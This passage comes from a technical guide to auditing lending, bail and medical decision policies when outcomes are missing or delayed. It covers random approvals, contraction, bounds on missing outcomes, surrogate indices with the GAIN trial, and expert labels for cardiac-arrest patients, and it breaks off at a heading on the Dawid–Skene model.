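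An auditor who compares groups should check the prior's calibration separately in each. If the prior is well calibrated for approved applicants overall but too pessimistic for those in group B, it is probably too pessimistic for rejected applicants in group B as well.

### Approving some rejected applicants at random

A lender can only find out how rejected applicants would repay its loans by lending to some of them. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) propose that lenders approve a small fraction of the people they would otherwise reject. In their experiments on three real datasets, approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how badly a lender's past decisions had distorted its data, at almost no cost. They also found that these approvals improved the quality of the lender's rejections, but that a lender judging itself by accuracy would see no reason to make them.

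The lender should choose these applicants by lottery, because loan officers would probably pick the most promising ones. An auditor learns more if the lottery includes only rejected applicants, because the lender already knows how its approved applicants repay. Monedo instead approved a random sample of all applicants.

The precision of the estimated default rate depends more on the number of randomly approved loans than on the percentage of rejected applicants who receive them. If a lender rejects 15,000 people a year and approves 2% of them at random, it makes 300 loans. If 120 of those borrowers default, the estimated default rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If this lender had the same approval and default rates as the one in the example, its TPR would be between 76% and 79%. A lender that rejects only 300 people and approves 5% of them at random makes 15 loans,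 and its margin of error would be about 25 points. Comparing two groups requires enough of these loans in each group.

Random approval is practical for a lender that lends a few hundred dollars for several months. It is much harder for mortgages, where each default is expensive and may take years to occur. A default can also damage the borrower's credit record. A lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, but someone who repays $200 might not have repaid the $2,000 they asked for.

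## When past decision-makers knew more than the records show

A judge deciding on bail sees the defendant in court, while an auditor sees only the file. Suppose a man's file shows a minor charge and no earlier arrests, but the judge detains him because his sister says he plans to leave the state. Nearly all released defendants with similar files return for trial. An auditor who fills in his outcome from theirs will conclude that he would have returned too, and count a sensible decision as a mistake. Every method that assumes outcomes are missing at random has this problem.

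For bail, Y = 1 means that a defendant, if released, would appear in court and not be arrested for a new crime before trial; otherwise, Y = 0. A released defendant counts as selected.

Suppose two judges each decide whether to release 100 defendants with identical files. In each group, the judge sees nothing worrying about 80 defendants, 5% of whom would fail if released. The other 20 show a warning sign that the judge sees but nobody records, and half of them would fail. The strict judge releases 60 of the 80 and none of the 20, while the lenient judge releases all 80 and 10 of the 20.

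| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Failed after release | 3 (5%) | 9 (10%) |
| Detained | 40 | 10 |
| Would have failed if released | 11 (28%) | 5 (50%) |

The auditor has only the first three rows. Of the 150 people released, 12 (8%) failed. Imputation from the files would therefore predict 4 failures among the 50 people detained, but the true number is 16.

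Information missing from the records is not always useful, though. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that a key problem with bail judges is that they treat noise as if it were a signal. An auditor can't assume either that a judge had a good reason for a decision or that she had none.

### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

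In medicine, hidden information can make a useless model look good. Doctors confirm a blocked heart artery by catheterisation (threading a tube into the heart's arteries), which they perform only on patients they suspect have a blockage. Some of these patients have abnormal electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Others have normal ECGs but alarming symptoms or blood test results. Suppose an ECG model is trained on the patients who were tested.

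| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 100 ill (10%) | 1,000, of whom 300 ill (30%) |
| Tested | 150, of whom 90 ill (60%) | 500, of whom 150 ill (30%) |
| Untested | 850, of whom 10 ill (1%) | 500, of whom 150 ill (30%) |

The model learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is correct for tested patients and badly wrong for everyone else.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this pattern in real records. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients at an American hospital to predict who would get a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. When the researchers checked untested patients' scores against heart attacks, deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days, the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means patients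 who had an event tended to get lower scores than those who did not.

The AUC depended heavily on which diagnosis the model was trained to predict. Models trained at a Chinese hospital to predict types of heart attack that often show on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same untested American patients. A model trained to predict unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, meaning it tended to rank patients in the wrong order. In a simulation, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent such a reversal. Reweighting did prevent it when the weights used each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended partly on what only the doctors knew.

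The 30-day events are an imperfect check, because a missed blockage does not always cause an event and events can have other causes. Some untested patients may also have been too frail for catheterisation. Still, an auditor of a triage tool should look for an outcome that the hospital records for all patients, tested or not.

### Contraction

Bail courts offer a partial solution because some judges release more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces contraction, a method that uses these differences to compare a model with judges without filling in any missing outcomes.

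1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose she releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them fail.
2. Choose a release rate at which to test the model, such as 70%, or 700 people.
3. Rank the 900 released people by the model's predicted risk and remove the 200 riskiest.
4. Count the failures among the other 700. If there are 42, the failure rate is 4.2% of all 1,000 defendants (or 6% of those released).
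5. Compare this with judges who release about 70% of their own defendants. If 60 of every 1,000 people who come before them are released and fail, the model does better at the same release rate.

The comparison is fair only if the judges get similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases by rota. The auditor can't test the model at a release rate above the most lenient judge's. If no judge releases more than half of defendants, the method can't evaluate a model that would release 70%. The estimate can also be imprecise because it uses only one judge's cases. In the example, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points.

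A less obvious problem is that contraction tests the model and the judge together. It keeps the judge's 100 detentions and adds 200 chosen by the model. If the model alone would have released 40 of those 100, the 700 people released in step 4 include 40 whom it would have detained. Suppose 6 of the 40 released people failed. The model alone would then have 42 − 6 = 36 failures, plus between 0 and 40 among the people it would have released but the judge detained. Its failure rate across all 1,000 people could therefore be anywhere from 3.6% to 7.6%. Contraction works best when the model would detain most of the people the lenient judge detained.

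The same records limit the range of the error rates an audit needs. Of the 900 people released, 810 complied, and contraction leaves 658 of those 810 released. Depending on how many of the 100 detained people would have complied, the combined policy's TPR is between 72% and 81%, and its FPR is between 22% and 47%. An auditor can calculate these ranges separately for each group if the lenient judge has enough cases in each.

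Comparing lenient and strict judges provides no outcomes for people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' consistent decisions as labels for such cases. These labels may help to train a model, but using them to audit the same experts assumes that the experts are right whenever they agree.

### Treating the decision as evidence

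Contraction discards the people whom judges detained. Another method fills in their outcomes, using the detention as evidence of hidden risk. Detention by a lenient judge is stronger evidence than detention by a strict one, because a strict judge detains many people who would comply. In the example of 100 identical files, the correct risk estimate is 28% for someone the strict judge detained and 50% for someone the lenient judge detained.

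The auditor fits two equations together, where g is a function that turns any number into a probability, x stands for the recorded features and z for the hidden factor:

chance of release = g(judge's leniency + a × x + b × z)

chance of complying = g(c + d × x + e × z).

For each detained person, the auditor works out which values of z are likely, given the file, the judge and the decision to detain. The imputed label is the person's chance of complying, averaged over those values, so it is a fraction rather than 0 or 1.

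This is close to Heckman's joint model of approval and repayment, which requires a recorded factor that affected approval but not repayment. Lenders rarely have one. In a court that assigns cases to judges in rotation, the judge's leniency is such a factor, since it affects which defendants are released but should not otherwise affect how they behave.

The method can evaluate a policy at any release rate, including one above that of the most lenient judge, but it needs stronger assumptions than contraction. It treats z as a single factor with a normal distribution, and it assumes that all judges give z the same weight and differ only in leniency. It also assumes that whatever makes judges more willing to release someone never makes that person less likely to comply. If one judge detains people because of their clothes or manner, the model will overstate how risky they were.

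### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

The auditor can estimate group error rates without a label for each detained person. If a judge released everyone, the failure rate among her defendants would be the failure rate for the whole population. No judge does this, so the auditor can plot each judge's failure rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, fit a line and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

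In the example, the strict judge releases 60% with a failure rate of 5%, and the lenient judge releases 90% with a failure rate of 10%. A straight line through these points gives a failure rate of 11.7% if everyone is released, while the true rate is 14%. The line gives too low a rate because the last people to be released are the riskiest. With many judges, some of whom release nearly everyone, the auditor can fit a curve and doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

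*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigned its 268 bail judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and a judge's leniency was largely unrelated to the recorded features of the defendants. Among defendants from the same court and time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained between white and Black defendants with the same Y, and the rest reflected a difference in how many in each group would fail. An estimated 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same Y.

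The same researchers then audited an algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input, and had it recommend releasing the safest 73%, the city's actual release rate. They needed two extrapolated numbers for each race: the share of people who would fail, and the share who would fail and whom the algorithm would release. Dividing the second by the first gives the FPR. The TPR follows from the release rate:

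TPR = (release rate − share who would fail and whom it would release) / (1 − share who would fail).

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would fail, and the algorithm would release them | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| FPR | 65% | 49% |
| TPR (approximate) | 85% | 83% |

On average, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same Y. About four fifths of this gap comes from defendants who would fail, because the algorithm recommended release more often for the white defendants in this group. An auditor who compared only the TPRs would have found a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

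Using only released defendants would have given an estimate 1.2 points lower, so hidden information made little difference to this result in New York, though that may not hold elsewhere. The method also assumes that arrests accurately reflect behaviour. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference in failure rates comes from policing instead, as Arnold and colleagues acknowledge.

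### When one automated rule decides everything

A lender that applies a single cutoff has no strict and lenient judges to compare, and no outcomes for applicants below the cutoff. An auditor can partly make up for this by using past changes to the cutoff. Suppose a lender required a score of 660 until June and 640 afterwards, and 20% of the borrowers it accepted after the change with scores of 640 to 659 defaulted. The auditor can assume that about 20% of similar applicants rejected before June would have defaulted too. This would be wrong if the economy or the mix of applicants changed at the same time, so the auditor should check whether borrowers with scores just above 660 defaulted at the same rate before and after the change. The records still contain no outcomes for applicants below 640.

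If the cutoff never moved, the auditor can only extrapolate from borrowers above it, and the estimates become less reliable further below the cutoff. Chu, Yang and colleagues offer another option for lending, which allows for information missing from the records. It relies on a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. Bücker could not find one in the German bank's records.

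### Bounds on the missing outcomes

An auditor who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate bounds. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants and 10% of those default, which is 7% of all applicants. The rejected 30% could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the overall default rate is between 7% and 37%. The TPR is then between 68% and 100% and the FPR between 19% and 100%, and more data will not narrow these ranges.

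A stated limit on hidden information will. *Hidden Tails* uses a number Γ (gamma) to limit how far the odds of default can differ between approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features. If p is the default rate among the approved, the rate among the rejected lies between

p / [p + Γ(1 − p)] and Γp / [1 − p + Γp].

With Γ = 1, outcomes are missing at random. With Γ = 2 and a default rate of 40% among approved applicants, the rate among similar rejected applicants is between 25% and 57%.

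The lender in the earlier reject inference example approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of them defaulted. It rejected 100 applicants in each of three risk bands. Among approved applicants in those bands, 20%, 40% and 60% defaulted. Applying the limit in each band gives these ranges.

| Limit on hidden information | Overall default rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mattered (Γ = 1) | 19% | 78% | 37% |
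| Γ = 2 | 15% to 24% | 74% to 82% | 30% to 47% |
| Γ = 3 | 13% to 26% | 72% to 85% | 27% to 54% |
| No limit | 7% to 37% | 68% to 100% | 19% to 100% |

The auditor needs the risk bands because applying Γ = 2 directly to the overall 10% default rate would ignore how much riskier the rejected applicants looked on file. The resulting range, 8.6% to 12.5%, would be far too low. The auditor could narrow the ranges further by assuming that loan officers' hidden knowledge never led them to reject the better risks. The default rate for Γ = 2 would then be between 19% and 24%.

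Γ can't be determined from the lender's records. *Hidden Tails* tests how much the choice matters by hiding about 55% of the outcomes of Lending Club loans whose repayment was known, in a way that corresponds to Γ = 3. It compares three models by tail risk, their average error on the applicants they predict worst. With Γ set to 1, the method ranked all 120 pairs of models and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3 and tail risk measured on the worst-predicted 5% of applicants, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. An auditor should therefore report results for several values of Γ, including the value at which the conclusion changes.

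Some outcomes happened but are missing from the records, for example because a patient went to another hospital. An auditor who can recover only some of them should start with those that could change the result most. In the same loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed 61% of the uncertainty about a model's tail risk, compared with 16% for outcomes chosen at random.

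### Comparing two policies

Bounds that are too wide to judge one policy can still show which of two policies is better. Suppose the lender is considering a new scorecard that would approve 700 applicants, as the lender did. It would reject 50 people whom the lender approved, 30 of whom repaid, and approve 50 whom the lender rejected. Both policies reject the same 250 applicants.

With no limit on hidden information, the current policy's TPR is between 68% and 100%, and the new one's is between 68% and 96%. Subtracting these ranges suggests that the new policy's TPR could be anywhere from 32 points lower to 28 points higher. But that calculation lets the 250 people whom both policies reject be good risks under one policy and bad risks under the other. If r of the 50 newly approved people would repay, and h of the 250 would, then

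difference in TPR = (r − 30) / (630 + r + h).

The difference is therefore between −4.8 and +2.9 points, and the new policy is better if more than 30 of the 50 would repay. The 250 affect the size of the difference but not its sign, so the lender could find out which policy is better by lending to some of the 50.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed this approach for several measures of performance. They tried it on a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, with about 48,000 records. They compared the algorithm alone with doctors who saw its scores, measuring how often decisions not to enrol a patient were correct. They had no record of which doctor made each decision, so they couldn't use differences in leniency between doctors. Instead, they assumed a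 limit on how much hidden information could have changed a patient's odds of enrolment.

Subtracting separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Removing the shared uncertainty gave a clear answer, in the doctors' favour, for every group except white patients under 65. Guerdan and colleagues warn that an analysis of synthetic data can't settle which policy is better in practice. The result also depends on their limit on hidden information.

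An auditor may also want to know whether any alternative to the current rule would be both more accurate and at least as fair. Under American employment law, a selection procedure with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a test that does not assume any limit on hidden information. The auditor fills in every missing outcome in the current rule's favour, counting people with missing outcomes as defaulters if the rule would reject them and as repayers if it would approve them. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups, without a larger gap in selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

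Suppose one of these filled-in labels is wrong, and a rejected applicant would have repaid. Correcting the label adds one error to the current rule's count. It also adds one to a competing rule's count if that rule rejects the applicant, but not if that rule approves them. The correction therefore can't make a competing rule look worse relative to the current one.

The test measures fairness only by selection rates, so a rule that passes could still have a larger gap in true positive rates. The test also requires records of both good and bad outcomes for every kind of applicant, which a lender with a strict cutoff can't provide. If the current rule passes, the auditor learns only that it could be among the best available, because the missing outcomes were filled in with values chosen to favor it.

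## Using early signals for outcomes that take years

Some outcomes, such as graduation or the repayment of a long mortgage, become known too late for an audit. An auditor can predict them from early signals, such as first-year grades or missed payments, if older records show how those signals relate to the final outcome.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The first comes from a test of the policy and contains people's features, the decisions they received and their early signals, but no long-term outcomes. The second, usually older, contains features, early signals and long-term outcomes, but doesn't need to include decisions.

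1. In the older dataset, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the features and early signals.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the test. Each person's prediction, called the surrogate index, is their surrogate label S. For a yes-or-no outcome it is a probability.
3. Compare the average prediction for treated people with the average for untreated people.

Suppose an employment office wants to know how a course affects employment after five years, but its trial has run for only one. In older records, 70% of people who had a job after one year also had one after five, compared with 30% of those who had no job after one year. In the trial, 50% of trained people and 40% of untrained people have a job after one year. The predicted employment rates after five years are

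trained: 0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 30% = 50%

untrained: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%.

The predicted effect is 4 percentage points, compared with 10 after one year, because some people later lose their jobs and others find work.

If training harms nobody's chances after five years, the auditor can use these predictions in the earlier group formula for the TPR. Suppose the policy would select 20% of jobseekers, and the predicted effect is 8 points for them and 3 points for the rest. The average across all jobseekers is 4 points, so the TPR is 8 × 0.20 / 4, or 40%.

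The index deals only with the delay. A rejected loan applicant has no payments to miss, so the auditor still needs one of the methods for selective labels.

### The two main assumptions

Let D be the decision, M the early signals and X the recorded features. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with the same".

*Surrogacy* requires that the decision affects the long-term outcome only through the early signals:

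Y ⊥ D | M, X in the test dataset.

A trained and an untrained person with the same features and early signals must therefore have the same chance of a job after five years. This assumption fails if the course gives people a certificate that helps them only when they look for their second job.

It can also fail without any such direct effect. Suppose motivation, which nobody records, helps people find jobs and keep them. Someone who found a job without the course is probably more motivated than someone who found one with its help, and more likely to be working in five years. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to handle unrecorded factors like this.

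*Comparability* requires that the early signals and features predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets:

Y ⊥ dataset | M, X.

This fails if the older records come from an economic boom in which even people with a slow start found work. The older records must also include people with the same combinations of features and signals as the people in the test.

The test must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. But the two datasets can't show whether surrogacy or comparability holds, because neither contains both decisions and long-term outcomes.

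### Predicting nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in 1980s California. A randomised trial in Riverside put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

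The researchers tried to predict this effect without using Riverside's long-term outcomes. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early signals were employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
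| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the programme's effect faded over time. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect.

The estimate from the index also had a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the estimate from the full nine years. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35%, but these figures imply a reduction of about 50%. Predictions vary less than real outcomes because they leave out later chance events.

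That precision depends on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Without surrogacy, six quarters of data show only that the effect was between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4 points.

The test was also easier than many audits would be. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and account for about 30% of the total effect, so the index had to predict only the rest. The other counties ran the same programme, whereas an auditor may have only records from a different programme or decade.

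Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could check both assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of signals, but they found no sign of failure with six. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) used the same data to estimate how the effect varied between people. The errors in its estimates also shrank as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

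Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same features and early signals. If this difference was similar for treated and untreated people, it would largely cancel out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's, which may explain why the estimate was still accurate. It would not cancel out in a comparison between Riverside and another county.

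### When a signal means different things in two groups

An audit that compares groups has this problem. Suppose a lender's older records show that 60% of borrowers who miss an early payment default, compared with 10% of those who don't. Among its new borrowers, 20% of group A and 30% of group B have missed an early payment. The index predicts default rates of

group A: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 20%

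group B: 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%.

The auditor would conclude that the lender's approvals turn out worse in group B. But suppose more people in group B have irregular wages, and often miss a payment and then catch up. If only 40% of those who miss an early payment default, the group's true default rate is

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%.

Group B now has the lower default rate, although the early data have not changed. The auditor can also calculate how different the groups would have to be to change the conclusion. The gap disappears if 43% of the borrowers in group B who miss an early payment go on to default, and reverses if the share is lower.

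Fitting a separate model for each group solves the problem if the older records contain enough completed loans from both. Otherwise, the auditor can use the early signal only where there is evidence that it works. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (Knowlton and Parast, 2025) proposes this for clinical trials, where researchers would measure the true outcome for the remaining patients. In the lending example, the auditor would wait for group B's loans to finish.

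### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have known for decades that early signals can also give the wrong answer within a single group. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion that a surrogate must provide a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. In practice, once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing the treatment must not help them predict the outcome. The surrogacy assumption of Athey and colleagues is a version of this criterion that also accounts for recorded features.

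Showing that a treatment improves the signal and that the signal predicts the outcome is too weak a standard, because the treatment can still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death, but increased cardiac deaths in later trials.

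A jobs programme could have the same problem if it pushes people into temporary work that leaves them no time to look for something better.

| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a job after one year | 60% | 40% |
| Of these, have a job after five years | 50% | 70% |
| Of the others, have a job after five years | 30% | 30% |
| Five-year employment predicted by the index | 54% | 46% |
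| **True five-year employment** | **42%** | **46%** |

The programme raises early employment, and people with an early job are more likely to be working later. The index predicts a gain of 8 points, but the programme causes a loss of 4.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- People with better signals tend to have outcomes at least as good.
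- The treatment improves the signal, or at least doesn't worsen it, across its whole range.
- Treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same signal.

The jobs programme breaks the third condition, because its early jobs are less likely to last. An auditor can check this condition only with long-term outcomes for both treated and untreated people, so the evidence has to come from an earlier study.

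An organisation can make an early signal less reliable by trying to increase it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the website, reduces the risk of mistaking these clicks for likely purchases.

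Outright reversals seem to be uncommon, at least on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom did not consider them a common problem. In 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month and lower after two years. Two months may therefore be too short to reveal a reversal. Reversals may also be more or less common at an employment office or lender than on a website.

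### How much a failed assumption matters

In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) simulated experiments with 10,000 people to find out how often the index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

| Situation | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | About 95% |
| A fifth of the effect bypasses the signal | 68% |
| Two fifths of the effect bypass the signal | 2% |
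| The signal has become a stronger predictor since the older data | 31% |
| The signal predicts the outcome in one group but not the other | 41% |

Chen also tested a warning check that compares the index with an estimate corrected using the outcomes already available. When a fifth of the effect bypassed the signal and a fifth of the outcomes were available, the check detected the problem in only about 14% of simulations. A larger sample makes a given failure easier to detect, but it also narrows the confidence intervals, so a smaller failure is enough to make them misleading.

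The same thing happened with real data from a marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. The index was off by about 25% and its intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, but the check raised a warning in 11% of trials. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that the index is right.

An auditor can instead report how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. For surrogacy, Athey and colleagues show that if the decision changes the outcome by at most c among people with the same features and signals, the true effect is within c of the estimate, provided that comparability holds. In the Riverside test, the programme could therefore have had no benefit only if it changed the outcome by at least 6.1 points among people with the same features and the same six quarters of signals.

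Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, do something similar for changes between studies. They start with the relation between signal and outcome in an earlier study, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate how often the treatment would be harmful in the new study. The result depends on how much they let the relation change, and they can't estimate that from the new study because it has no long-term outcomes.

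Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. Such a library would give auditors a better starting point, but *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an accurate prediction in one experiment doesn't guarantee accuracy in another.

If some long-term outcomes are already known, the auditor can use them to make the choice of signals less risky. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) start with an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy. They compare it with estimates based on different sets of signals and choose the one with the smallest estimated error, counting both bias and random variation.

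### Monitoring a policy while outcomes are pending

A policy that stays in use always has recent decisions whose outcomes are unknown. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It may last days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for a medical prediction.

The first outcomes to arrive can be misleading. Suppose a lender made 100 one-year loans six months ago, and 20 of them will default, a true default rate of 20%. So far ten have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying. An auditor who uses only the loans with known outcomes will calculate a default rate of 100%, while one who counts every other loan as good will calculate 10%.

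The second method also distorts comparisons between groups. If the lender only recently began lending to group B, that group's loans have had less time to go wrong and will look safer than they are. The auditor should therefore compare loans of the same age.

Even then, the earliest cases may differ from later ones. In one of Chen's simulations, the treatment's effect grew as more people joined the experiment, but outcomes were available only for those who joined first. Methods that used these outcomes to correct the predictions produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect only 57% of the time.

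Many organisations monitor the features of new cases during the blind period and investigate if they change. Solozobov tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change in the mix of transactions. When the features stayed the same but different transactions became fraudulent, it did not detect the change, and no method that looks only at features could. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their transactions resemble ordinary ones.

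Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. This has the same weakness as using a lender's scores to label its rejected applicants. If the relation between features and outcomes changes, the probabilities become wrong, and so does the accuracy estimate.

Early signals are more informative because they show what happened after the decision. A rise in missed payments can reveal that borrowers are struggling even if new applicants look the same as before. But if the lender starts offering payment holidays, missed payments will fall whether or not fewer borrowers eventually default, and an index fitted on older loans will make the new loans look safer than they are.

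## Using expert and language-model judgments as labels

For some decisions, no later event will show whether they were right. For example, a social media company may remove a post for harassment, or a screening tool may reject a job applicant as unqualified. Harassment and qualification are matters of judgment, so the auditor has to ask someone to judge. Auditors can also ask experts what would have happened under a different decision. That question has a factual answer, but experts can only estimate it because nobody will ever learn it.

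### Asking experts about patients who died

Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors believe a patient will not wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support and the patient dies. The death then seems to confirm the prognosis, although some of these patients might have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to estimate the missing outcomes of 1,431 patients who died at one American hospital. About 61% died after doctors withdrew life support. The rest died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment too.

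The experts met by video in groups of three or four. A presenter described each case, showed brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and answered questions from the patient's record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven categories from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The work took 1,032 expert-hours, or about 43 minutes of expert time per patient.

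| Chance of recovery | All experts thought it at least this high | Experts disagreed | All experts thought it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 227 patients (16%) | 686 (48%) | 518 (36%) |
| 5% | 70 (5%) | 373 (26%) | 988 (69%) |
| 10% | 18 (1%) | 185 (13%) | 1,228 (86%) |

An auditor could report that 16% or 64% of these patients had at least a 1% chance of recovery, depending on whether all the experts must think so or only one. Neither figure measures how many withdrawals were wrong, because a family may reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible.

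Elmer and colleagues checked the experts' judgments in two ways. They showed experts 34 of the cases again at least a year later, and the experts usually chose the same category. They also mixed in 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. The second check was easy to pass, because the experts saw these patients' records up to discharge, when signs of recovery were probably plain, and because an expert who was too optimistic about everyone would also have passed. The experts knew that the other 1,431 patients had died.

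### Model rankings on certain and uncertain cases

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to evaluate models that predict recovery. They had 1,068 "certain" cases with known outcomes and 1,429 "uncertain" cases with only expert estimates. They turned each expert's category into a probability, normally the category's upper limit, and averaged these probabilities to get the label. If three experts chose 0–1%, 1–5% and 10–25%, the label is (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.10.

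For the certain cases, the table gives the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). For the uncertain cases, it gives the average gap between the prediction and the experts' estimate.

| Model | AUC, certain | Brier score, certain | Gap from experts, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
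| Neural network, moderately fitted to experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strongly fitted to experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees, experts' average as label | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Decision trees, all uncertain cases labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The networks have nearly identical AUCs. The network trained only on known outcomes has the best Brier score but ranks last on uncertain cases. The network strongly fitted to the experts has the worst Brier score but ranks first on uncertain cases.

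The strongly fitted network is still not a good model, because its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50% chance of recovery for everyone. Most of the expert estimates were 1% or lower, so a model can come close to them by predicting a very low chance for nearly every patient. The decision trees show the same weakness in the test. Trees trained as if no uncertain patient could have recovered came closer to the experts' averages than trees trained on those averages. An auditor who scores models against expert estimates should therefore include one that predicts almost no chance for everybody, to see how much of the agreement comes from predicting low chances.

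A model's performance on cases with known outcomes can't show which way of labelling the uncertain cases is right. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models using ten ways of handling patients whose outcomes were uncertain. The models did about equally well on known outcomes, but for 19.6% of the uncertain patients in the test data, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted more than 10%.

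Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against averaging the estimates of experts who fundamentally disagree. If one expert sees no chance and another sees a 50% chance, the average of 25% matches neither view. The auditor can instead repeat the audit with the most pessimistic and the most optimistic estimates and report both results.

### Combining judges with the Dawid–Skene model

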